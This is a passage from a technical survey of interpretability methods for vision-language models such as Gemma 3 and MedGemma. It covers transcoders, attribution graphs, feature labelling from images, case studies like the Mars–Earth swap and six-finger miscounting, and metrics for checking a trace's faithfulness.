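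Dead features in the early layers are a problem for tracing because these layers hold the first nodes from which a researcher could learn what a soft token contains. Yang and colleagues believe that features for colours and simple patterns exist there, but they could not find consistent themes in the examples that activate them. They also found layer 11 unusually hard to interpret and attribute this to its global attention, which mixes information from the whole sequence. They do not report the same difficulty with Gemma 3 4B's four other global layers.

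The near-duplicate visual features in their graphs are a separate problem. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders, attributes much of the redundancy in such graphs to similar features appearing in several layers. A cross-layer transcoder might replace a chain of "fur" features with a single node.

It would not merge everything, because if 60 soft tokens show fur, the fur feature is still active at 60 positions. *DifFRACT*, which traces image generators, handles this by summing a feature's contributions over all positions after computing the graph. This shrinks a typical graph for an image feature from about 10,000 nodes to between 900 and 1,000. However, a positive contribution at one position can cancel a negative one elsewhere, and the combined graph would then show neither.

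Size is the main obstacle to cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. With 40,960 features per layer, their decoders would have about 62 billion parameters, roughly fifteen times as many as the model. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B, a text model with 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100s. The model's activations on 300 million tokens would have taken up about 20 terabytes, but the team compressed them to 4.

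Zhuo and colleagues limit the total number of active features per token across all layers, rather than fixing the number in each layer. Their transcoders then use 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one, on average, in the last layer. This lowers FVU by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in the hardest layers. The method could suit Gemma 3, but both groups worked with text models, so their results don't show how many visual duplicates would disappear.

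### One dictionary or one per modality?

In both recipes for Gemma 3, image and text tokens share a dictionary. This matches the model's design, in which each layer has one MLP that applies the same weights at every position.

FLUX.1, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, turns noise into a picture over several steps, guided by a text prompt. In its first 19 blocks, image and text positions have separate MLPs and exchange information only through attention. *DifFRACT* therefore trains separate transcoders for image and text positions in 16 of those blocks, for a total of 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each.

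All 32 transcoders use an L1 penalty, whose weight determines how strongly training pushes activations towards zero. A weight that suited the text stream left too many image features active, and one high enough to fix this ruined the reconstruction of text, so the final weight for images is six times the weight for text.

| | Image stream | Text stream |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
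| Share of variance unexplained | 4–30% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Active features per position | 82–605 | 23–394 |

Without information about how far the generation had progressed, the text transcoder at layer 6 had about twice the error, while the image transcoders at layers 6 and 12 were hardly affected.

*DifFRACT* suggests that reconstruction error is lower for text because the text MLPs change their input less. Another possible reason is that FLUX pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most of the text examples are padding, which may be easy to predict. The gap in error therefore doesn't show that images are inherently harder to explain than text.

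Researchers could try separate transcoders for image and text tokens on Gemma 3, because they know which positions hold image tokens. One transcoder would replace the MLP at image positions and the other at text positions, and the formula for the edges would stay the same. Each transcoder could then have its own number of active features. Current recipes use 48 or 64 active features for a patch of plain blue sky, the same number as for a face or a word.

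However, separate dictionaries make it harder to tell whether pictures and words share features. If the model represents "otter" with the same direction in both, a single feature in a shared dictionary can be active on both the photograph and the word. Separate dictionaries would list that direction twice, under different feature numbers, and researchers would have to match the entries by comparing their vectors. A shared dictionary might instead make features look shared when they aren't. If its training data has few image tokens, it might assign a picture to the nearest text feature because it has no better match. To study sharing, it would make sense to train both kinds and check whether they agree.

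### Can researchers use Gemma Scope 2 instead?

Gemma Scope 2 is a free collection of SAEs and transcoders that Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so using it for images would save researchers from having to train their own.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma Scope 2 on activations from text, with no images. The text came from the same distribution as the text part of Gemma 3's pre-training data. For the instruction-tuned models, they continued training on chats that combined users' prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with replies generated by the Gemma models.

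Neither the model card for the 4B version, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, nor the release's landing page, Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), mentions image tokens. Researchers should therefore treat the transcoders' accuracy on images as unknown and measure their FVU on image tokens before drawing a graph. They should also count the active features, because McDougall and colleagues mainly use JumpReLU, with which an unfamiliar soft token could activate hundreds of features or almost none. The count would not reveal a problem in a TopK transcoder, which keeps roughly the same number of features active even on input it represents badly.

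The model card lists cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models, which take no image input. The collection therefore doesn't solve the problem of duplicate visual features in the 4B model.

### Labelling a feature from pictures

To interpret a text feature, a researcher can collect the words on which it is most active and read them in context. The same search for a feature on image tokens returns pictures with a grid position in each, and the researcher has to work out what those positions have in common.

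Yang and colleagues search 18,000 ImageNet pictures, 10,000 Cauldron pictures and about 20 million text tokens. To guess which part of a picture a soft token describes, they use the maps built from SigLIP's attention matrices. The method, called attention rollout, has five steps:

1. They run the picture through SigLIP and take the attention weights from its last few layers. Each row of an attention matrix gives the shares in which one position reads from all the others.
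2. In each layer, they keep the heads that concentrate on the fewest positions and average their matrices.
3. They add 1 to each position's weight on itself, because the residual stream also carries its old vector forward. They then rescale each row to sum to 1.
4. They multiply the matrices of the different layers, which follows attention through several layers in a row.
5. They reduce the result to one row for each of the 256 soft tokens, arrange the row as a grid, stretch it to the size of the picture and display it as a greyscale heat map.

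For example, suppose position A gives 20% of its attention to itself and 80% to position B, while B attends only to itself. After step 3, A's row is 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for B. After two such layers, A keeps 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for itself, and the remaining 0.64 goes to B. The heat map for A would therefore be brighter at B.

The order of multiplication matters in step 4. If each row represents a position receiving information, the last layer's matrix belongs on the left, so that the map traces from the soft token back to the picture. The paper's formula puts the earliest layer on the left. This may only be a notation error, but anyone who reuses the method should check the order.

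The method leaves out SigLIP's MLPs. It also assumes in step 3 that the old vector and the attention output matter equally, although one may be much larger than the other. Both shortcuts may help explain why the maps sometimes miss the relevant region.

A more basic limitation is that the heat map is computed for the soft token, regardless of which feature is being labelled. If a fur feature and a water feature are both active on the same token, the researcher sees the same map for both. The map also stops at the end of SigLIP, so it doesn't reflect information the token may have picked up from other image tokens through attention by layer 20 of the language model.

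*DifFRACT* instead shows where each feature is active by laying its activations over the generated picture as a 32 × 32 grid. Among the hand-picked examples, some layer 6 features mark vertical edges or red regions. In layer 12, one feature marks hands gripping something, and another follows the boundary between light and shadow. The method displays 256 features from each transcoder it examines, chosen by a score that favours features with sharp peaks on a reasonable number of prompts.

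The same kind of map would work for Gemma 3 with a 16 × 16 grid, and it would distinguish the fur feature from the water feature if they were active on different sets of tokens. The map would still need to be interpreted with some caution. In FLUX, each image position has to produce its own part of the picture, but Gemma 3 produces only text, so training does not directly force it to keep information about a region at the matching position.

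### What labelling costs

Computing the activations for a graph of about 1,000 features takes 20 H100 hours, compared with 20 minutes for the graph itself. The heat maps for all 28,000 pictures add only two hours but take up about two terabytes. At 20 hours per 1,000 features, covering all 5.6 million features of the 64-fold transcoders would take over 110,000 H100 hours, so Yang and colleagues compute activations only for features in the graph they are studying.

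Training transcoders on images takes a lot of compute, partly because pictures are repetitive. A paragraph of a few hundred words can supply hundreds of different training examples, but the 256 soft tokens of a simple photograph may be no more informative than one word. The image encoder also has to process every picture.

Yang and colleagues add 20 to 100 internet pictures related to the one they are tracing, to get more useful examples. For a photograph of a sea otter, adding 30 otter pictures made the features much easier to label. This could also make the labels too narrow, because if the extra pictures all show otters, a feature for any wet brown animal will look like an otter feature. Including pictures of seals, beavers and wet dogs would help to distinguish the two kinds of feature.

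People then name the features, because Yang and colleagues consider automatic labelling too expensive. Even with good examples, they find some distinctions difficult. When the model solves a sum shown in a picture, for example, it is hard to tell features that help calculate the answer from features that only represent it.

### Does each feature have one meaning?

Damianos and colleagues tested their features by counting how many different tokens activated each one across 10,000 samples from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. The corpus contained 2,413 distinct tokens.

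| Distinct tokens that activate the feature | Share of features | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 4 |
| 2–20 | 36.4% | 14,903 |
| 21–100 | 51.4% | 21,045 |
| 101–500 | 9.2% | 3,762 |
| 501–2,412 | 2.9% | 1,201 |
| All 2,413 | 0.1% | 45 |

They count only the four features in the first row as having a single meaning and conclude that the model spreads information over overlapping sets of features. But being active on only one token is a much stricter standard than representing one concept. A perfect feature for dogs would fail it, because it should be active on "dog", "dogs" and "puppy".

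Arithmetic also rules out a high score. Damianos and colleagues report that frequent tokens activate 35.4 features per layer on average and rare ones 49.4. Even if each token activated the same 35 features every time it appeared, there would be about 84,000 token-feature pairs, or about two tokens on average for each of the dictionary's 40,960 features.

The count also seems to include any activation, however rare. If the 45 features in the last row were active every time a frequent token appeared, that token would have at least 45 active features, more than the average of 35.4, so they are probably active on each token only some of the time. One weak activation in an unusual caption could therefore stop a feature from being counted as having a single meaning.

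The 1,246 features in the bottom two rows are better evidence of a problem. They are active on more than a fifth of the tokens in the corpus, so they are unlikely to represent narrow concepts. Labels based on their few strongest examples could be misleading in a graph.

The test doesn't work for image tokens, because a soft token has no vocabulary entry and may never occur twice. A fairer test would adapt the one Paulo and colleagues used for text, with new pictures to pick out instead of passages.

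## What have traces of Gemma 3 found?

Traces of Gemma 3 4B offer plausible accounts of how the model names a planet, recognises an animal, adds two numbers and miscounts fingers. Only the planet account comes with an intervention described in any detail. Yang and colleagues, who presented the work at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, report five findings from their transcoder graphs:

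| Picture | Main nodes in the circuit | Intervention described |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | Planet features, then a feature for Mars that joins picture and word | Swap with Earth features |
| Mars | Planet features, then rocket and space-shuttle features | None |
| Sea otter | Sea lions, animals with "sea" in their names, the Pacific coast | None |
| An addition problem | Numerals, then mathematical operations | None |
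| A hand with six fingers | A visual hand feature, then features for five | None |

The main text refers to more detailed experiments in the appendix, but the supplement's text describes only traces.

### Mars, and the swap with Earth

The prompt is a photograph of Mars followed by "This is the planet". In the graph, the soft tokens activate visual features such as a generic planet detector. These activate more specific features, which in turn activate a single feature for both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. This joint feature contributes most to the score for "Mars".

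Yang and colleagues then traced the same words with a picture of Earth and identified the visual features that represented Earth. Using the Mars picture again, they suppressed its Mars features in the middle layers and switched on the Earth features. The later features and the output became Earth-related.

Each change is a small addition to the residual stream. To move a feature from its activation z to a chosen value v, they add

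(v − z) · d

where d is the feature's decoder vector. For example, suppressing a Mars feature with an activation of 5 subtracts 5d, and the layers above compute their outputs from the altered stream.

The swap shows that the Earth features can change the answer. It doesn't show that the Mars features were needed for the original answer, because it suppressed them and activated the Earth features at the same time. Activating the Earth features strongly enough might have the same effect even if the Mars half of the circuit were wrong. Suppressing only the Mars features in a separate run would help test this, as would a run that makes an equally large change to unrelated features.

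Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the replacement model rather than on Gemma itself, so the result may not apply to Gemma. They judged the changes in the replacement model's predictions by inspection and give no success rate over many pictures. People also decided which features belonged to "Mars" and which to "Earth", so another team might have grouped them differently. Yang and colleagues say this reliance on human effort makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

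### Why does Mars activate "space shuttle"?

In the same graph, planet features in the mid-lower layers activate features for rockets and space shuttles, though the image shows neither. Yang and colleagues interpret this as an association of ideas that comes purely from visual features.

The order of the prompt supports part of this claim. The photograph comes before the word "planet", so the word can't affect the image tokens. If the space-shuttle features are active at image positions, something in the picture must have activated them.

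However, the features may not be independent of language. SigLIP learned to represent images by matching them with captions, so its vectors already reflect how people describe pictures. Captions that mention planets often also mention spacecraft, and the encoder could have learned to associate the two from them.

The label may also be too narrow. If space shuttles activate the feature most strongly and planets activate it more weakly, it may be a general feature for outer space, in which case there is no association between two separate concepts to explain. Examples from the whole range of activations would help show whether the feature is specific to space shuttles or covers outer space in general.

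It is also unclear whether the space-shuttle features affect the answer. A simple test would be to switch them off and check whether the probability of "Mars" changes, but Yang and colleagues don't describe such a test.

### The sea otter and the sea lion

Gemma writes "seaotter" as two tokens, so this case needed two graphs. The first explains "sea", which had a probability above 90%. The second explains "otter", with "sea" added to the prompt.

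The otter picture strongly activates a sea-lion feature in both graphs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the animals' similar appearance and suggest that the language model may have a purely visual space of its own. They found another feature for animals with "sea" in their names, including sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers. A third feature covers the Pacific coastline from California to Japan, where sea otters mostly live.

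The sea-lion feature has another possible explanation. The first graph keeps features that influence the prediction "sea", which is also the first word of "sea lion". A feature that helps the model name sea lions could therefore contribute to this prediction even if sea lions and otters looked quite different. The feature for sea urchins and sea slugs fits this explanation better than the visual one, since those animals have little in common with a sea otter except the word "sea" in their names.

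Yang and colleagues also report that sea otters, seals and beavers activate some of the same features in higher layers. This is better evidence for visual similarity because the names "seal" and "beaver" don't start with the word "sea". Both explanations can be true, for different features. Pictures of river otters and sea urchins would help distinguish them, because a feature for appearance should respond to the river otter and one for the name to the urchin.

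### Addition in a picture

In the addition case, the model sees an image of an unfinished equation, such as 1 + 2. Low in the graph, the soft tokens activate features for numerals, including one for numbers from 0 to 5. Features for mathematical operations appear in the middle-upper layers.

Yang and colleagues also found that the model represents the number three in several ways. One feature is active mainly on charts, with attention roughly on the "3" of an axis. Others are active on groups of three objects. This suggests some information about quantity passes through the encoder, although the group-of-three features could also be responding to a typical arrangement of three things.

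The main text and the supplement differ on where the addition happens. According to the main text, the model seems to compute partly in visual space, because intermediate layers contain visual features for the resulting numeral. The supplement by Yang and colleagues suggests that the features for mathematical operations do the sum in semantic space, but it does not analyse that part of the circuit.

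The graph alone can't settle this, because a visual "3" feature may only represent an answer computed elsewhere in the model. A swap like the one for Mars and Earth would give better evidence. For example, researchers could trace 1 + 3, copy its features for the second numeral into the run on 1 + 2, and check whether the answer changes to 4. They could then change only the visual "3" features to see whether the answer depends on them.

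### Why does the model count five fingers?

Given a picture of a hand with six fingers and the words "The number of fingers in the image is", Gemma answers 5. The graph shows a short route from the soft tokens through features associated with five to the output. A visual feature for a hand, combined with the number five, appears to drive the answer. The model therefore seems to recognise a hand and give the usual number instead of counting the fingers.

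Features for the number two also appear in the upper layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that a hand activates them because hands come in pairs, and that "say a number" features help activate them.

Their explanations of the mistake don't quite match:

| | Main text | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Features for six | Suppressed to the level of unrelated numbers | None found in the graph |
| Information about the hand | The encoder emphasises the general meaning "hand" | A visual hand feature, rather than a semantic one, drives the answer |
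| Likely cause | The encoder's emphasis, plus competition between features | The encoder represents six fingers too weakly, or the model ignores them |

The supplement reports that the logit for "6" is no higher than the logits for other wrong digits, such as 7 or 1. This could happen because the model suppressed a "six" feature or because no such feature received much support. To show suppression, researchers would need to find the feature and identify what lowers its activation.

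An attribution graph is poorly suited to finding the missing feature. The graph includes only active features, so it would leave out a feature that the model had suppressed to zero. It could also leave out an active feature, because it explains only enough output tokens to cover 95% of the probability. If "5" alone reached that threshold, the graph would explain only "5", and a feature that raised "6" without affecting "5" would be pruned. The feature's absence from the graph is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

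Yang and colleagues lean towards blaming the encoder because they found features for groups of three elsewhere but nothing comparable here. A more direct check would be to train a simple classifier on the soft tokens to distinguish five-fingered hands from six-fingered ones. If it worked on new pictures, the information would have reached the language model, and the mistake would lie in how the model used it. Researchers could also suppress the hand feature and see whether "6" becomes more likely.

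The answer may depend on attention too. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow (2026) traced conflicts between a picture and a vision-language model's prior knowledge to a small set of attention heads. Some control the flow of information, and others write answer tokens directly into the residual stream. If the finger mistake works in a similar way, it is partly caused by the attention weights, which attribution graphs hold fixed.

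### Do pictures and words meet at layer 20?

Yang and colleagues report that features in the earlier layers mostly belong to one modality, and that features combining visual and semantic concepts appear only from around layer 20 of the model's 34 layers. The joint Mars feature is their clearest example of a combined feature.

Some of Yang and colleagues' other observations point to different depths. In the addition graph, pictures of digits activate numeral features in lower layers, and the supplement suggests that visual and semantic representations of simple concepts may merge earlier. Yang and colleagues also place the integration in the middle layers, around layer 15, based on reconstruction error, and describe the visual and semantic streams as merging in the final layers. These observations could all be true if the representations merge early for digits and late for planets, but then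 layer 20 isn't a general boundary.

To locate a boundary, they would need to count the joint features in each layer using a fixed definition of "joint", but they report no such count. The claim is based on features that people labelled in a few graphs, each of which contains only features that influenced a particular answer.

Some late joint features may also result from the task. Just before the model writes "Mars", a feature that promotes that word is useful whether the input was a photograph of the planet or a sentence about it. The feature would look joint because both inputs lead to the same next word. Researchers could reduce this problem by looking only at image positions, where the model doesn't have to produce a word.

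He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models*. They built graphs from correlations between neurons and found that connections across modalities consolidate with depth around a small set of hub neurons. This fits the idea that models combine images and text gradually, but it doesn't single out layer 20 of Gemma 3.

### Which parts of the picture matter for a word?

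In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos and colleagues look for the image patches that lead the model to produce a particular word in a caption. For a noun or adjective such as "red", they score each patch and then remove the highest-scoring ones, which should make the word much less likely if the scores are accurate.

The score adds up the contributions of the dictionary's features:

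S_dec = Σ f_i (d_i · g)

Here f_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its decoder vector and g is the gradient of the word's logit with respect to the MLP's output. The gradient is the rate at which the logit changes for small changes in that output. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 whose decoder direction raises the logit by 0.2 per unit contributes 0.6. A patch's score is the sum of these contributions over all features and layers at that patch.

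They computed the scores once with transcoders and once with SAEs, using photographs from Flickr30K. They then set the top 1, 5 or 10 patches to zero and measured the word's probability and the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy is higher when probability is spread over more words. In the examples they show, removing the transcoder's patches lowered the probability more and raised the entropy more than removing the SAE's patches. The difference was clearest for the top 5 and top 10 patches.

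The paper claims that transcoders have "stronger and more stable effects", but supports this only with individual examples. It doesn't report the average effect over a set of captions, how much the effect varies, or a comparison with removing random patches. Without averages, it is hard to judge whether the effect is stronger in general, and readers can't judge its stability from a few selected pictures.

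### Why the two maps should be nearly the same

The comparison has a further problem, which a short calculation can show. The calculation is not in the paper. Take one layer and one patch, and let h be the MLP's output. The dictionary reconstructs h as Σ f_i d_i + b, where b is its decoder bias, and leaves an error e. The sum of the active features is therefore h − b − e. Putting this into the score gives

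Σ f_i (d_i · g) = h · g − b · g − e · g

The individual features have disappeared. The main term, h · g, depends only on the original model, so it is the same for both dictionaries. Damianos and colleagues trained both of them to reproduce the MLP's output, so the difference between the two scores at one layer is

S_transcoder − S_SAE = (b_SAE − b_transcoder) · g + (e_SAE − e_transcoder) · g

This assumes, as the paper describes, that the score is a plain sum over all features and that both methods use the same gradient. If the code took absolute values or kept only some features, the terms would not cancel.

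The two dictionaries had almost the same average FVU, so their errors have similar sizes, but those errors can point in different directions. For example, suppose h is (3, 1) and g is (1, −2), with no bias, so the score h · g is 1. Subtracting an error of (0.5, 0) from h changes the score to 0.5, while subtracting (0, 0.5) changes it to 2. Each error's squared length is only 2.5% of that of h. Two maps can therefore rank patches differently even when both dictionaries reconstruct the output well.

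The bias could have a similar effect. One dictionary might represent the average output on image tokens through its bias, which the score leaves out, while another might use a feature active on every image token, which the score includes. The two maps would then differ because of how the dictionaries divide the same output.

So even if the transcoder kept its advantage across many captions, that would not show that its features describe the model's computation better. The obvious baseline is h · g, which requires no dictionary. If h · g selects equally good patches, neither the SAE nor the transcoder is needed for this task. If the transcoder does better, researchers would have to explain why leaving out its error and bias improves the map.

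The score includes what the MLPs write at each patch but leaves out the original soft token, which can affect the answer directly through attention. It can also count the same influence more than once, because the gradient at layer 5 includes effects that pass through the MLP at layer 9, which has its own score.

Transcoders have an advantage over SAEs for following a path from one feature to another through an MLP. The attribution graphs use this advantage but the patch scores don't, so the patch experiment provides little support for the graphs.

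### When the question doesn't need the picture

Damianos and colleagues also paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" and "What is the capital of France?" with unrelated photographs. When they again removed the top-scoring patches, the probability and entropy hardly changed. The patches had no clear connection with the answer.

If the model doesn't need the photograph to answer "50", removing any ten patches should make no difference. The lack of change therefore confirms that the model ignored the picture, but it doesn't show that the patch scores are accurate. A ranking always has a top ten, even when all the scores are close to zero, so comparing the size of the scores with those for captions would be more useful.

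The attribution graphs are a better test because they could have shown strong connections where none should exist. Damianos and colleagues report minimal connections between image tokens and the answer in these graphs. They show this in examples as well. They ran the control only with transcoders, so it doesn't test whether graphs built with SAEs would wrongly link the image to the answer.

### Can the shape of a graph reveal a hallucination?

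Damianos and colleagues then asked whether graphs of wrong answers differ from graphs of correct ones. They studied 150 of Gemma 3 4B's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark for hallucinations about images. They used annotations generated by GPT-5 to label 100 answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct.

They described each graph with five numbers. Path depth is the average number of nodes along a path, and layer span is how many layers the path crosses. Token distance is how far apart the path's ends are in the sequence. Contribution entropy measures how evenly activation is spread over the features, and the top-1 fraction is the strongest feature's share of that activation.

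| Measure | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers | Effect on classifier (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path depth | 3.138 | 3.129 | +0.02 |
| Layer span | 32.30 | 32.34 | +0.27 |
| Token distance | 69.6 | 64.5 | −0.43 |
| Contribution entropy | 3.748 | 3.705 | −0.15 |
| Top-1 fraction | 0.0502 | 0.0531 | +0.20 |

The differences in the last three rows are statistically significant at p < 0.01 but small. Token distance differs by 7%, and entropy by about 1%. The SHAP method divides a classifier's prediction among its inputs, and here a positive value pushes the prediction towards "hallucinated". Layer span has the second-largest SHAP value even though its averages are almost identical and don't differ significantly, so its importance may be partly noise.

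Damianos and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the five numbers. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the answers and tests on the remaining fifth, using a different fifth each time.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five graph measures | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.603 ± 0.027 | 0.68 ± 0.02 |
| Random guesses | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.548 ± 0.012 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
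| Always "hallucinated" | 0.50 | 0.398 | 0.50 |

An AUC of 0.68 means that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on hallucinated answers and its accuracy on correct ones. A value of 0.60 could mean that it detects 60 of the 100 hallucinations and wrongly flags 20 of the 50 correct answers. F1 for one kind of answer combines the share of those answers that the classifier finds with the share of its labels of that kind that are right. The values in the table fit an average of the F1 scores for both kinds. Always answering "hallucinated" gives an F1 of 0.80 for hallucinated answers and 0 for correct ones, an average of 0.40.

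The AUC of 0.68 is quite uncertain because it comes from only 150 answers. A standard approximation for 100 answers of one kind and 50 of the other gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.77. The stated ±0.02 is much narrower and probably doesn't include the uncertainty from the small sample. The random baseline is also higher than its expected long-run value of 0.50, another sign that the scores are noisy. The data support a weak signal, but they can't show how well the classifier would work on other questions or models.

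The signal may not come from the circuit's structure either. Token distance, which has the largest effect on the classifier, depends partly on the length of the answer and the position of the traced word. If Gemma's correct answers tend to be longer, the classifier could be detecting length. A fair comparison would include one classifier given only the lengths of the question and answer, and another given only the model's confidence. Damianos and colleagues call their result preliminary and don't claim that it competes with detectors that use the model's output.

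He and colleagues' correlation graphs also contain information about a model's behaviour, so the general idea is reasonable. But those graphs connect neurons that tend to be active together, so their success doesn't validate the five measures taken from transcoder graphs.

### Why does a medical model change its answer when the wording changes?

Some of the most thorough interventions on a Gemma 3 variant concern the wording of questions. MedGemma is a collection of Gemma 3 variants trained on medical text and images, according to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*. The 4B version can answer questions about chest X-rays, but rephrasing a question may change its answer from yes to no.

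Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, collected 158 such cases and looked for the cause with a Gemma Scope 2 SAE at layer 17. They compared the SAE's features on the last token of each question and found that Feature 3818 often changed the most. It is much more active on formal wording than on casual wording:

| Question | Activation of Feature 3818 |
|---|---|
| "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 |
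| "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 |
| "Is cardiomegaly present?" | 312 |
| "Big heart?" | 23 |

The word "evidence" appears in both of the first two questions, so the feature isn't simply detecting that word. Sadanandan and Behzadan propose that formal wording activates the feature, which makes the model more cautious and more likely to answer no.

They tested this with activation patching. For each case, they subtracted the change in Feature 3818 from the model's activations on the reworded question. On average, this recovered 44.8% of the change in the margin (the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no"). It reversed the answer in 23 of the 158 cases, or 15%. Other features and layers must therefore be involved in most of the changes.

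As a control, they applied the same patch to 158 cases where the answer had stayed the same, and the margin moved by only 0.03 logits. This control is weak if the feature barely changed in those cases, because the patch would then subtract almost nothing.

A second, more convincing control compared Feature 3818 with another feature that had similar average activation. Setting Feature 3818 to zero on every question reduced the share of questions with a changed answer from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Setting the other feature to zero left the share almost unchanged, at 15.4%. The Mars and Earth swap had no such comparison.

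The explanation doesn't fit every case. In one example, MedGemma answers no to "Does this show atelectasis?" and yes to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" The second question is more formal, so Feature 3818 should have pushed the answer towards no.

This mechanism also seems to involve mostly text. On questions about whether a finding is present, MedGemma 4B changed its answer when the wording changed for 18.2% of questions with the real X-ray and 44.3% with a blank image. The model is therefore sensitive to wording even without information from the picture. Feature 3818 doesn't explain how image tokens contribute to a diagnosis.

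### From one feature to a candidate circuit

The page for SAIL Lab's *MedGemma Circuit Tools*, released by the same researchers, proposes a two-stage circuit to explain how Feature 3818 affects the answer. In the proposed circuit, Feature 3818 at layer 17 responds to the wording and influences Feature 12139 at layer 29, which helps determine whether the answer is yes or no. The April 2026 version of *PSF-Med* analyses only layer 17, so its experiments don't test the second stage.

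To test it, SAIL Lab trained a transcoder for each of the two layers on text from radiology reports. The page gives the share of variance that each one explains:

| Test text | Layer 17 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Clinical questions from PSF-Med | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| General Wikipedia text | 88.4% | 96.1% |

SAIL Lab takes the larger drop at layer 17 as evidence that the model's handling of formal wording there is specialised for medicine. But the figures measure reconstruction of the whole MLP output, and the handling of formal wording may be a small part of that. The drop could come from anything else the layer does with general text.

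The two transcoders also can't reveal the whole circuit. They could show a direct connection from layer 17 to layer 29, but any influence that passes through the MLPs in the 11 layers between them would remain unexplained. Researchers would also have to find the new transcoders' counterparts to Features 3818 and 12139. Feature 3818 comes from an SAE on the residual stream, which includes the output of earlier layers and attention. If the information about wording comes from those earlier layers or attention, the layer 17 transcoder may have no matching feature.

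It is unknown whether the tools would work for a trace that includes the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan's follow-up, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), reports that Gemma Scope 2 SAEs reconstruct MedGemma's activations with an R² of about 0.997, but this was tested on medical and general text. SAIL Lab trained its transcoders without image tokens and lists their accuracy at image positions as untested.

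## How can a multimodal trace be checked?

A trace can contain sensible features and still misdescribe the model. Its transcoders may miss something that the answer depends on, or they may produce the right numbers through a computation that the model doesn't use, and no single test detects both faults.

### Does the replacement model give the same answer?

A low FVU at every layer doesn't guarantee that the replacement model's output is close to the original's. FVU counts errors in all directions equally, but an answer may depend on a direction in which activations hardly vary. If only 1% of the variance in an MLP's output distinguishes a hand with five fingers from one with six, a transcoder can miss that difference completely and still have an FVU of 0.01.

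Errors also build up from layer to layer. Each transcoder is trained on inputs from the original model, but in the replacement model it receives inputs that earlier transcoders have distorted. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model for their 18-layer model using a dictionary with an average reconstruction error of just 11.5%, yet it matched the original on only half of the harder prompts.

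The direct test is to run the full replacement model on image prompts and compare its predictions with the original's. Agreement on the top token is a coarse measure. KL divergence compares all the probabilities:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the replacement model's. If the original gives "Mars" 0.9 and "Earth" 0.1 while the replacement gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both models rank "Mars" first, but the KL divergence is 0.23 nats.

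Researchers should use prompts that the model can't answer without the picture, which they can check by substituting a blank image. To find which positions cause the damage, they could also insert the transcoders only at image positions, then only at text positions, then at both.

### How much of the graph consists of errors?

The local replacement model always matches the original because error nodes make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of a graph's influence passes through error nodes, using the influence matrix B described earlier. Only embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other, and their influences on the output add up to 1. The replacement score is the embeddings' share:

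Replacement = Σ B(e→t), over all embeddings e

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. Let c_v be the share of node v's input that comes from features and embeddings rather than errors. The score averages c_v over all nodes with inputs, weighted by their influence on the output t:

Completeness = Σ B(v→t) c_v / Σ B(v→t)

The output itself has a weight of 1. Zhuo and colleagues give both formulas in this form.

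A graph can score high on completeness but low on replacement. On one text prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while their per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the gap. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If each step keeps 80% of the influence free of errors, 2.3 steps keep 60%, while 3.7 steps at 78% each keep only 40%. The Gemma 3 traces use per-layer transcoders in a 34-layer model, so low replacement scores would not be surprising.

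### Why image and text errors need separate scores

A small invented graph for the answer "Mars" shows how an average can mislead. It has a "say Mars" feature at a text position and a "planet" feature at an image position.

- The "Mars" logit gets 0.90 of its input from "say Mars", 0.05 from the embedding of the word "planet" and 0.05 from a text error node.
- "Say Mars" gets 0.80 from the image feature, 0.15 from the word and 0.05 from a text error node.
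- The image feature gets 0.30 from a soft token and 0.70 from an image error node.

The image feature's influence on the output is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The four kinds of source then have these shares:

| Source | Calculation | Influence on "Mars" |
|---|---|---|
| Soft token | 0.72 × 0.30 | 0.216 |
| Image error node | 0.72 × 0.70 | 0.504 |
| Word | 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.15 | 0.185 |
| Text error nodes | 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.05 | 0.095 |

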